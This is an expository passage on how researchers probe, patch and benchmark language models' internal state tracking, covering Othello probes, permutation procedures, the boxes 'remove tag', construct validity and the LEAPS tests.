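The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Such boards were absent from the training data, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the board state encoded in its activations to predict moves.

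*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe computed the board, not the model. The probe's high error rate on the untrained network is evidence against this, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely ruled it out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for linear probes that predicted whether each disc was black or white.

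A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A linear probe cannot combine two facts in this way, so the earlier probes failed even though the model's activations contained the information. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the tester chose the wrong description of the state.

The linear result also made the intervention simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02.

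### Later doubts about Othello

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network could not be relying on its internal board alone. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network apparently uses the board alongside other methods.

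*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticizes the use of 64 separate probes, one per square, because they cannot measure whether the squares form a meaningful whole. It uses a method designed to avoid this weakness to retest whether seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, represent the board internally, and presents the results as more direct evidence that they do.

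A more serious problem is that several descriptions of the state may be readable at once. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe cannot determine which one the model uses. As described earlier, their Othello networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Training directly rewards a network for representing the squares that affect the next move. The network learns the other squares only indirectly, because they help with later moves or because the same weights also serve positions where those squares matter. In their Othello network, probes were less accurate on squares that didn't affect the next move. The direct training signal clearly helped the network represent the squares that did, but had no clear effect on the others.

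Finding that the network represents the board also doesn't show how it computes that representation. Vafa and colleagues cite work that found a "bag of heuristics", or many small rules, instead of one general method. One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, which is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistakes.

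### Four procedures for following permutations

A model's complete procedure is easier to identify if the possible ones are known in advance. Li, Guo and Andreas chose a task for which theory suggests several methods: tracking the order of three or five objects as they are rearranged. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and trained small transformers on 90% of them to give the order after every rearrangement, with no written reasoning. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text.

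They considered four procedures.

- The *sequential* procedure applies one update per layer, so each state comes from the one before.
- The *parallel* procedure finds the state in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length. With three objects, it can do this by counting flips and rotations. Nobody knows a method of this kind for five objects.
- The *associative* procedure is the pairwise merging described earlier, which continues until one combined update covers the whole series.
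- The *parity-associative* procedure first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then finds the rest of the answer by merging.

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and the eight updates swap the objects in places (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 5), in that order. The associative procedure needs three layers.

| Layer | Updates combined | Effect on ABCDE |
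|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BCADE |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | ABDEC |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | CABDE |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | AECBD |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | BCDEA |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | CEBAD |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | DACBE |

The last merge treats CEBAD as an instruction to take the third object, then the fifth, second, first and fourth. Applying this to BCDEA gives DACBE, the same order as making the eight swaps one by one. CEBAD describes only what the last four swaps do, and the objects are never in that order at any point in the story.

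Other positions do the same for their own most recent updates. The states after five, six, seven and eight updates therefore all appear in the third layer, and none of them is computed from the one before. Seven layers are enough for 100 updates, since 2⁷ = 128. The sequential procedure would need 99 layers, so a 12-layer network could not use it for the whole series.

### How probing and patching distinguish them

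Each procedure predicts which states a probe can read at each layer. For patching, Li, Guo and Andreas used pairs of series that differed only in the first update. They restored the activations from the start of the series up to some position and looked for the shortest stretch that brought back the original answer. The length of that stretch shows how far information about the first update has travelled. The table gives the predictions for eight updates.

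| Procedure | States a probe can read after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | All 8 from some fixed layer on | 1 before that layer, all 8 from then on |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8, with odd or even readable for all 8 from an early layer | 2, 4, 8 if both series are odd or both even; otherwise a partial restoration leaves the parity wrong |

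*Parity* is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, of which 60 are odd and 60 even. Each swap changes an even order into an odd one or an odd order into an even one, so after eight swaps the order must be even. Counting the swaps is therefore enough to rule out 60 of the 120 orders. With three objects, counting swaps rules out three of the six orders.

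Parity is easy for a transformer to compute because it doesn't depend on the order of the swaps. Parity alone is a poor shortcut, but a network that also works out the rest of the arrangement has a complete method. A test designer can make parity useless by allowing only even rearrangements, as in the 60-state task that He and colleagues used.

### What the trained models did

With both three and five objects, some models matched the associative predictions and others matched the parity-associative ones. For each model, probing and patching indicated the same procedure. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential procedure. They also found no evidence of the parallel procedure, even with three objects, for which a parallel method exists. They caution that matching the predicted patterns is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a procedure, so the real mechanisms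 may be messier than the idealized ones.

The models' attention patterns gave further evidence. Parity-associative models had "parity heads", parts of an early layer that gather information mainly from odd-parity updates. The strongest of these heads favoured odd updates at 90% of the series lengths tested with three objects and 84% with five. In associative models, no head exceeded 6%.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly their training length of 100 updates, then became much less accurate. Associative models generally handled longer series than parity-associative models, which still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. In a separate experiment with five models, the researchers increased the training length in stages. After training on 25 updates, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two associative models could handle 50.

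The merging method itself probably doesn't cause the drop. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network designed to merge as many times as the length of the series requires. With five objects, its error rate stayed very low on series much longer than those in training, while the error rates of GPT-2 and Mamba did not.

### Chance, and how to steer the choice

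Which procedure a model learned depended partly on chance. Changing only the random seed that set the order of the training data could lead a model to learn the other procedure. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative procedure if they had first trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative procedure if they had not. Model size made little difference. A tester therefore cannot assume that a retrained model uses the same procedure as the original.

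The procedure was visible early in training. Models that became parity-associative first learned the parity of the whole series and then the exact order, while associative models improved on both at the same time.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which procedure a model learned by training it on an intermediate task first. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative procedure, even Pythia models already trained on text, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. To encourage the associative procedure, they trained new models to predict the next item in artificial documents. The "words" were the six rearrangements of three objects, and each document favoured certain words, as texts on a topic do. Every model trained this way learned the associative procedure. Documents of uniformly random words had no effect, so the effect came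 from the patterns in the documents rather than the extra training.

These results come from small models whose training data included the correct state after every update, which is much more information about the state than language models usually get. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same procedures for ordinary language. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the permutation task into code with occasional print statements that reveal part of the state. Transformers trained to predict the next token still failed, while suitable recurrent networks did well. On the boxes task, Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B combined the relevant changes in parallel at the last word, without stepping through earlier states.

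### What counts as genuine tracking

Whether a network that merges updates tracks state depends on the definition of tracking, which could require step-by-step simulation, a procedure that is correct for every history, or only the right behaviour.

If tracking means simulation, the associative models fail, because they do not compute each state from the one before. The practical argument for this standard is that a system that repeatedly applies the same update rule can in principle continue forever, while a network with a fixed number of layers can merge only a limited number of updates. But the standard also excludes every transformer that handles more updates in a single pass than it has layers, however accurate it is. Merging updates can still give the correct final state, just as adding a column of numbers in pairs gives the correct sum.

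Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a state that a simple function can read from the activations but could not have read directly from the input. They recommend interventions to check that the network uses this state, but deliberately do not require the network to simulate the effects of actions. The associative models appear to meet these conditions, at least at the lengths they can handle. They therefore support one half of the internal-state claim, that the model holds a state, but not the other, that it updates this state step by step.

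Requiring correct answers for every history suits the associative procedure better. Merging updates always gives the same result as applying them in order, and so does the parity-associative procedure in its ideal form. The trained networks do not meet the requirement, because they fail beyond a certain length. For five objects, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can meet it in a single pass, unless TC0 = NC1. The requirement becomes useful once it includes a length, such as "correct for all series of up to 100 updates". No test could check all of these, because there are about 10²⁰⁸ series of 100 rearrangements of five objects, but evidence about the procedure gives a reason to expect success on the untested ones.

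One reason to judge a model by its behaviour alone is that users depend on its answers, whatever produces them. This approach also avoids having to choose a probe, a choice that was misleading in the first Othello study. Vafa and colleagues add that findings about a network's internals may not reflect how it behaves on new data, and probes of the taxi models were accurate even though the models' routes were incoherent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that a program could perfectly predict the next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, and that it seems unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game.

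A table is not a realistic explanation for series of 100 rearrangements, but the objection still applies in a weaker form. Associative and parity-associative models give almost the same answers at the training length, so a behavioural test at that length would not distinguish them. They differ on longer series, where a parity-associative model tends to give a wrong order with the right parity. A tester could have found this from answers alone, but only by trying longer series and scoring parity separately, and the reason to do so came from analysing the procedure.

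## Turning a discovered procedure into new test questions

If researchers know which procedure a model follows, they can predict where it will fail and write questions for those cases. Tang and colleagues did this with the boxes task in a study presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026. They studied three open models. They did most of the analysis on CodeLlama-13B, checked the main results at a larger size on Llama-3.1-70B, and used Gemma-2-2B in place of the 70B model for patching experiments that would have taken too much compute on the larger model.

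### Do the models update the boxes as they read?

The study's main probes used CodeLlama's activations at the last word of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". For each of the 100 possible objects, one probe predicted which of the seven boxes held the object or that it was absent, and another predicted only whether it was in the box named in the sentence. Only the second kind did well, reaching nearly 90% accuracy.

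That figure is less impressive than it looks because any one box holds about a seventh of the objects, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 86% of the time. To account for this, Tang and colleagues also measured how many of the box's objects the probes found (recall) and how many of their "yes" answers were correct (precision) at three places in the text.

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
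|---|---|---|---|
| Box numbers in the operations | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word before the answer | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Recall and precision show that the probes can decode most of the information about a box's contents only at the last word, and that they make many mistakes even there. Accuracy alone is misleading because it is almost as high during the story as at the end.

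The model could still follow the sequential procedure at that last word. If it does, probes for the box's earlier states should work best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B, even on stories where the models answered correctly. They conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question specifies the box.

The model gathers the objects that the story puts into a box by a kind of lookup. Some parts of the network find earlier mentions of the box's number and pass on their positions in the text, and other parts use those positions to copy the objects mentioned there. CodeLlama uses much the same mechanism for "The apple is in Box 1" and "Put the apple in Box 1". Removals can't work this way, because the model has to leave the removed object out.

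### The remove tag

Patching is awkward for studying removals because the effect to explain is the absence of a word. Swapping in a different removal can also produce an impossible story. Tang and colleagues therefore gave the model the same story with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0", and compared the scores it gave each object as the next word.

Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story, but the removed object gained least and so fell in the ranking. It also fell, but less, when the question was about a different box. Most of the models tested from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families showed the same pattern, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Those two had no code in their pretraining, so training on code is probably not the cause.

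To find the source of this effect, the researchers trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as "never there", "there" or "removed". In a removal sentence, the probes could read this label at both the object's name and the box number, but more accurately at the box number. When the researchers erased the information the probes had used at the object's name, in early layers, the model named the removed object again and still named the others in the box. Erasing it at the box number had no effect on removals, even when they did so across many layers at once.

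The procedure they propose has three steps.

1. When the model reads "Remove the hat from Box 3", it adds a "remove tag" to its representation of the word "hat".
2. When the question arrives, the model gathers objects and tags from the whole story.
3. The tag lowers the hat's rank as an answer, whichever box the question is about.

The model also computes which box the hat left, but the interventions indicate that its answer hardly depends on this. How the tag affects the later layers is still unclear, because attempts to trace the rest of the route failed.

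This faulty rule causes no errors in the original dataset, where each object occurs only once. The generator also never removes an object from a box that does not contain it, so a model could score 100% on these removals without checking the box number.

### Three new kinds of question

Tang and colleagues looked for stories in which removing an object from one box and suppressing it everywhere lead to different answers. They wrote three kinds of stories, 300 of each, and tested CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on them. The examples below are shortened.

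| Kind of story | Example | Right answer | Object wrongly suppressed (13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that lacks the object | The cup is in Box 0 and the hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The hat | 84%, 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | A coin is in Box 0. A coin and a key are in Box 3. Remove the coin from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The coin and the key | 56%, 27% |
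| Object removed and put back | The cup is in Box 0 and the pen is in Box 1. Remove the pen from Box 1. Put the pen in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The cup and the pen | 62%, 1% |

These rates need a baseline, because a weak model also leaves out objects for other reasons. The published results include no matched stories without the misleading removal, but another experiment in the study provides a rough baseline. On ordinary stories with one removal, CodeLlama named 83% of the objects still in the box, so it missed about 17%, far less than 84% or 56%.

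The 62% for objects put back is harder to interpret. On stories with a single "put" and no removal, CodeLlama often named either the objects in the box at the start or those added later, but rarely both, so it could omit the pen in the example even without using a remove tag. The natural control is the same story with the pen absent at the start and no removal.

Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this third error. If the tag alone decided the answer, the larger model should have failed here too, so it must have some way for a later "put" to override an earlier removal. Tang and colleagues treat all three predictions as confirmed, but only two were confirmed for the larger model.

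The first kind of story may also be unfair, because "Remove the hat from Box 0" is impossible to follow if the hat is in Box 3. A careful reader might ignore the instruction or assume that the writer meant Box 3. The prompt for such stories should state that impossible instructions have no effect. Stories with the same object in two boxes avoid this ambiguity, so they are the best of the three kinds for showing that a model doesn't use the box number.

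### Does erasing the tag repair the answer?

A model can make the predicted error for reasons unrelated to the predicted mechanism. The researchers therefore took the stories in which a model had wrongly suppressed the object, and in each one they erased the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence.

| Kind of story | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that lacks the object | 66% | 59% |
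| Same object in two boxes | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and put back | 24% | 50% |

The tag appears to be the main cause of the errors in the first two kinds. In the first, for example, CodeLlama failed on 84% of the stories and the repair worked on 66% of those, so the tag accounts for failures in roughly 55% of all the stories. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried each layer separately and reported the best one.

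The 24% for objects put back is consistent with the suspicion that many of those errors have another cause. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also correctly order the removal and the later "put", which erasing a tag cannot do. The 50% for the larger model is weak evidence because an error rate of 1% in 300 stories leaves only two to four stories to repair.

### A procedure for other tests

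The same approach can improve other tests whenever researchers have a specific idea of what a model does.

1. Describe the suspected rule precisely enough to write it as a program. Here the program deletes an object from every box whenever the story removes it from one.
2. Run this program and a correct simulator on many generated stories, including kinds that the existing test leaves out. If the two never disagree on the existing test, that test cannot detect the rule.
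3. Write questions on which they disagree, and matched controls of the same length and wording on which they agree.
4. Count how often the model makes the particular error that the rule predicts. A fall in overall accuracy is weaker evidence, because unfamiliar stories may be harder for many reasons.
5. Disable the mechanism and check that the predicted error disappears while the model's other answers stay the same.

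The boxes study shows why researchers should also intervene before writing the questions. The probes read removals more accurately at the box number than at the object's name. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the model links each removal to a particular box, and would have had no reason to write any of the three kinds of question. More generally, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a causal role in a model's behaviour most reliably predicted whether it would answer unfamiliar kinds of input correctly.

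An earlier study of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, shows why the matched controls are useful. In a text such as "Ann and Tom went to the park. Ann gave a ball to", the next word should be "Tom". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that the model identifies the name that occurs twice and excludes it. This procedure should fail more often if another sentence mentions Tom, because both names then occur twice. With such a sentence added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated Ann's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

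*Interpretability in the Wild* concedes that people could have found these examples without studying the network. They could also have found the box examples that way, since putting an object back is an obvious case to try. Analyzing the network gives a reason to choose certain cases out of a great many, and it predicts which wrong answer the model will give.

That prediction can also fail, as it did for Llama-3.1-70B. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding about a model's internals is useful for evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour. They compared four families of methods and judged that none yet fully meets all three standards. They consider probing reproducible, but say it only "maybe" meets the other two.

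The mechanism suggests further test questions. In CodeLlama, without worked examples in the prompt, a removal from another box affected the answer more when that box was described close to the one in the question. If this matters in practice, the model should wrongly suppress objects less often as the two descriptions move apart. Moving an object out of a box also seems to attach a remove tag to the object, so "Move the coin from Box 0 to Box 1" might cause the model to omit a second coin when asked what is in Box 3.

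Once these questions are written, using them doesn't require access to activations, so anyone can test a closed model with them, although the last step of the procedure is then impossible. They should have a separate score because they target the weaknesses of particular models and may make those models look worse than others with different weaknesses.

### How far the findings reach

CodeLlama dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024. Without instructions or worked examples, CodeLlama gave a completely correct answer for only 12.6% of non-empty boxes after a single operation, so much of the analysis looked only at the first object it named. The analysis describes how a model that tracks state poorly sometimes handles removals correctly, and stronger models may handle them differently.

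The closest study to a replication on newer models supports the first half of the account. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their stories had three boxes with one object each, followed by one swap, such as "Swap the items of Box S and Box R". Copying the activations from the end of the swap sentence into another story mainly affected answers about the box that the original question was about. If the models updated all the boxes at once, it should have changed the answers about every box. Copying the activations from the point where the answer begins had a stronger effect, and it did so for all three boxes.

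Oh and Demberg conclude that the models keep the original box-object pairs and apply the swap when they look up the answer, which agrees with Tang and colleagues. But Oh and Demberg leave "put" and "remove" operations to future work, so their experiments do not show whether these models use a remove tag.

The models may also keep a record of the boxes that linear probes missed. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) found a large gap between probes in locating each object after every sentence of bAbI stories. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations was right 42.0% of the time, while a more elaborate decoder reading the same activations was right 98.1% of the time.

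However, that decoder did much of the tracking itself. It combined evidence from successive sentences to work out where each person was and who held each object, then applied a built-in rule that a held object moves with its holder. A similar decoder that had to read each sentence's activations separately scored only 46.2%, even though it was non-linear and used the same rule. Liu's result therefore shows that the activations describe each event well, but it gives little reason to think that they also contain a complete, updated record of where everything is.

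The findings also don't show how the models would do if they could reason in writing. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* with two newer models that had to archive unlocked files. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When the model reasoned in writing before each action, this fell to about 2%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

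Reasoning did not remove the problem of outdated information. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message that its lock had been switched. The model still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without reasoning and in 21 of 75 with it. A "put" that follows a removal also cancels an earlier fact, so testers should try the new box questions both with and without written reasoning.

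## Comparing the results with people, other tests and practical work

Suppose a model does well on a boxes test that meets every requirement so far. The questions are new, no known shortcut answers them, and the score holds up on longer stories. Anyone who concludes that the model "tracks state" must still show that moving objects between boxes represents the ability in general. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be measured directly, such as openness to experience. Four parts of it matter most here.

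| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example for a tracking test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover every important part of the ability | A test with only overwrites fails, because it leaves out additions and swaps |
| Convergent | Scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability | Models that do well on boxes also do well on shuffled cups |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with those on tests of other abilities | Box scores rank models differently from recall scores |
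| Criterion | Scores agree with an outcome outside the test | Coding agents with higher scores make fewer edits based on outdated copies of a file |

Convergent evidence, a correlation between tests of the same ability, means little without discriminant evidence, a weaker correlation with tests of other abilities. If scores on boxes and cups correlate across models, both tests may measure state tracking. But if both correlate just as closely with scores on a history quiz, all three may only reflect differences in model size.

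### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often published benchmarks provide such evidence. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with similar benchmarks, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52,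 where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The review makes eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies them to state tracking.

| Recommendation | For a state-tracking test |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Say which updates, lengths and conditions the claim covers |
| Measure only that ability | Check separately that the model can produce the answer format |
| Use representative questions | Sample from a stated range of updates and lengths |
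| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report scores on both the old and the new version |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions and templates private |
| Compare models statistically | Give an interval for every score |
| Analyse the errors | Separate lost objects from misread sentences and invalid answers |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why success on boxes should carry over to stories or code |

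Bean and colleagues illustrate the last point with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of "logical reasoning". Researchers need to take the same care when they treat a test about boxes as a test of "state tracking".

### Looking for an ability behind the scores

With 19 tests, a table of correlations has 171 different entries. A *latent factor model* tries to explain them with a few hidden quantities, called factors:

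x = Lf + e

For one language model, x lists its scores on all the tests and f lists its strength on each factor. L is a table of *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The last term, e, covers chance and anything peculiar to one test, such as confusing instructions. Two tracking tests have convergent validity if both load on the same factor, and discriminant validity if a recall test loads less on that factor.

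Suppose general strength is the only factor, with loadings of 0.9 for boxes, 0.8 for cups and 0.7 for recall. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Boxes and cups then correlate at 0.72, boxes and recall at 0.63, and cups and recall at 0.56. These correlations are fairly high, even though the example includes no factor specific to tracking.

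If boxes and cups correlated at 0.90, general strength would leave 0.18 of that correlation unexplained. A second, independent factor with loadings of 0.40 for boxes, 0.45 for cups and 0 for recall would account for this remainder, and "state tracking" would be a reasonable name for it. A factor model can therefore separate what all the tests share from what only the tracking tests share.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this approach to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The models answered by choosing a letter, without written reasoning. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Kearns therefore added size to the equation by modelling each factor as w log(n) + ε, where n is the number of parameters, w is how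 much the factor depends on size, and ε is the part that size does not predict. Kearns also rescaled the scores, because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve between the guessing rate and 100%.

In the plain factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks share. With both changes, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. "Tracking shuffled objects", in which people swap things, loads on the third factor, which is strong mainly in the largest models. Kearns associates this factor with multi-step reasoning and state tracking. But "Temporal sequences" also loads on it, and in that task the model must work out when someone could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. This requires ruling out times rather than updating a state, so "multi-step reasoning" is the safer name for the factor.

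Rescaling the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor. It split the variation in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%) as rescaling the scores and including model size. The results therefore point to rescaling as the cause, whereas Kearns concludes that including model size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the ordinary measures of fit.

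The new model also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47). The difference is not statistically significant, and a single task, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of it. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, since many models on the leaderboard are close variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac, who studied the same leaderboard earlier, cut 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. The method suits the question well, but so far it gives only weak evidence of a separate tracking ability.

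### LEAPS: similar recall, different tracking

Yen and colleagues built LEAPS to measure abilities that recall tests miss. It has six tracking tasks.

| Task | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Cups | Where three balls are after swaps among five cups |
| Coins | How many coins three piles hold after additions, removals and swaps |
| Orderbook | How many shares a new order would trade, and at what price, after many earlier orders |
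| ML Dev | The next useful command in one of several parallel model-training projects |
| Code tracking | What a few lines of a file contain after a series of commits (recorded changes) |
| Commit re-ordering | Which two neighbouring commits are in the wrong order |

In the six pattern-learning tasks, models predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors or chess, a reviewer's ranking of papers, market movements (in two tasks) and real events. The researchers tested 30 models on inputs ranging from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 for open models and 512,000 for five commercial models. They told the models not to use code to solve the tracking tasks.

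All five commercial models were close to perfect on recall. The table shows their LEAPS scores in standard deviations above or below the average across all models and lengths.

| Model | Tracking, 8,000 tokens | Tracking, 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
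| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| Naive baselines | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.04 |

The five models tracked state almost equally well on short inputs but differed widely on long ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash came last in tracking but second in pattern learning, which is some evidence that the two kinds of task measure different things. But each commercial model answered only 50 questions per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

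At 512,000 tokens, these models were often no better than the naive baselines on Cups, Coins and Orderbook, and sometimes worse. The baseline for Cups guesses at random, the one for Coins repeats the starting numbers, and the one for Orderbook repeats the quantity and price in the question.

A baseline that repeats the starting numbers led Yen and colleagues to revise the Coins test before anyone used it. In the first version, additions and removals were equally likely, so the piles hardly changed on average and the baseline scored very well. The researchers then gave each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink. The scoring is still generous, because an answer loses only one point for each coin it is off. If the piles were spread evenly between 0 and 100 coins, a program that always answered 50 would score about 75%. The researchers report extra Coins results for four models, which scored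 about 60% at 128,000 tokens.

A second version of Coins raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%. This lowered scores on shorter inputs by as much as half, and Yen and colleagues infer that models handle additions better than swaps. That agrees with the theory, but more swaps also make the starting numbers a worse guess, so a model that did no tracking would lose points too. In another experiment, listing the Orderbook events in reverse order made almost no difference. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not process the events one by one, but a model that had lost track in both versions would give the same result.

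Cups tests search as well as tracking. The story describes 100 tables with five cups each, but the question concerns only one table, so on average one swap in a hundred matters. A careful reader could ignore the rest. Some reasoning models instead worked through the swaps in writing until they reached their limit of about 16,000 tokens.

This affects one of the study's more surprising findings, that reasoning models often did worse than their base models. On tracking tasks with 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored higher than its base version (0.97 against 0.46), so it can evidently do the tasks when they are short enough. At 16,000 tokens it scored lower (−0.23 against 0.29), and it stayed behind on longer inputs. Raising the output limit to 32,000 tokens brought no further improvement, so a slightly higher limit does not solve the problem. Yen and colleagues also write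 that a person with enough time could solve all the tracking tasks perfectly, but they did not test people.

### Reading the LEAPS correlations

Yen and colleagues correlated the scores of 23 models at 96,000 tokens to see whether the tasks measure distinct abilities. Most tracking tasks correlated moderately with one another, as convergent validity requires, but Cups had low correlations with all the other tasks. ML Dev and Code tracking also correlated clearly with several pattern-learning tasks, including chess and forecasting, and the researchers acknowledge that tracking and pattern learning "may be intertwined".

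The result for Cups is awkward, because shuffling objects is the most direct test of tracking in the set. Cups may measure something that the other tasks do not, or it may have been too hard at these lengths. Random guessing gets 20% of the balls right, and the average score across all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens was 26%. If most models were guessing, their ranking would be largely random and would not be expected to correlate with other results. Repeating the analysis on inputs short enough for many models to succeed would distinguish these explanations. On the recall tests, by contrast, scores near 100% leave little room for models to differ, so a weak relationship with tracking would not prove that the abilities are separate.

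The high correlations are also hard to interpret. If the five commercial models take the top five places on two tests and the other 18 are ranked at random on both, the expected rank correlation is still 0.51. With 23 models, a correlation above about 0.41 is statistically significant, so two unrelated tests could easily appear to measure the same ability just because a few models are better at everything. Among 66 pairs of tasks, about three would pass this threshold by luck alone. Some of the 23 models are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same network, which further weakens the evidence.

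A simple improvement would be to report correlations separately for the open models or among models of similar size. Fitting a factor model would require many more than 23 language models. For now, LEAPS gives good evidence that models with the same recall scores can differ greatly at tracking, and much weaker evidence that tracking is a separate ability from pattern learning.

### How people compare

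Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 readers on their short stories about someone tidying a room. The readers' stories had four levels of complexity, from one object in one place to three objects moving among three places. They tested models on these levels and a fifth, with four objects and four places. Readers had 40 seconds for each story and 15 seconds to answer. Half of the questions were open ("The key is in the…") and half offered two options.

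| Question format | Simplest level | Hardest level for readers | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Two options | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

The gap between the formats at the hardest level is mostly due to guessing. If readers who had lost track guessed evenly among the three places in one format and the two options in the other, about half of all readers knew the answer in each. Accuracy did not depend significantly on how early in the story the object appeared, so the decline seems to come from the number of things to follow rather than the length of the story.

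These averages exclude readers who scored below 50% in a format, seven people for the open questions and five for the others. With them, the averages would have been below 72% and 77%. It would be better to exclude people using separate attention checks, because excluding people for low scores on the main questions raises the human average.

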